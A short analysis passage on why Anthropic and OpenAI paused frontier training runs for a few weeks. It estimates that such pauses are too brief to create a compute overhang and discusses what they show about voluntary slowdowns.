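Anthropic's delay is longer and has a different cause. The company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

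These pauses are too short to reveal an overhang. The world's computing capacity grows by about 15% in six weeks, which equals about two weeks of progress by the same formula. The lost time would also be hard to detect. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-week delay changes the time horizon by 9% and a six-week delay changes it by 30%. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was far wider, running from 8.5 to 55 hours.

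OpenAI's researchers used most of the capacity that the restrictions on Astra had freed, so little unused compute built up. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One reviewer, thezvi, had the impression in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, which doesn't suggest a large advance.

The pauses show that a leading company can choose to stop a major training run without a law or treaty and restart within weeks, but not that it could hold out for a year while competitors kept going. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January.
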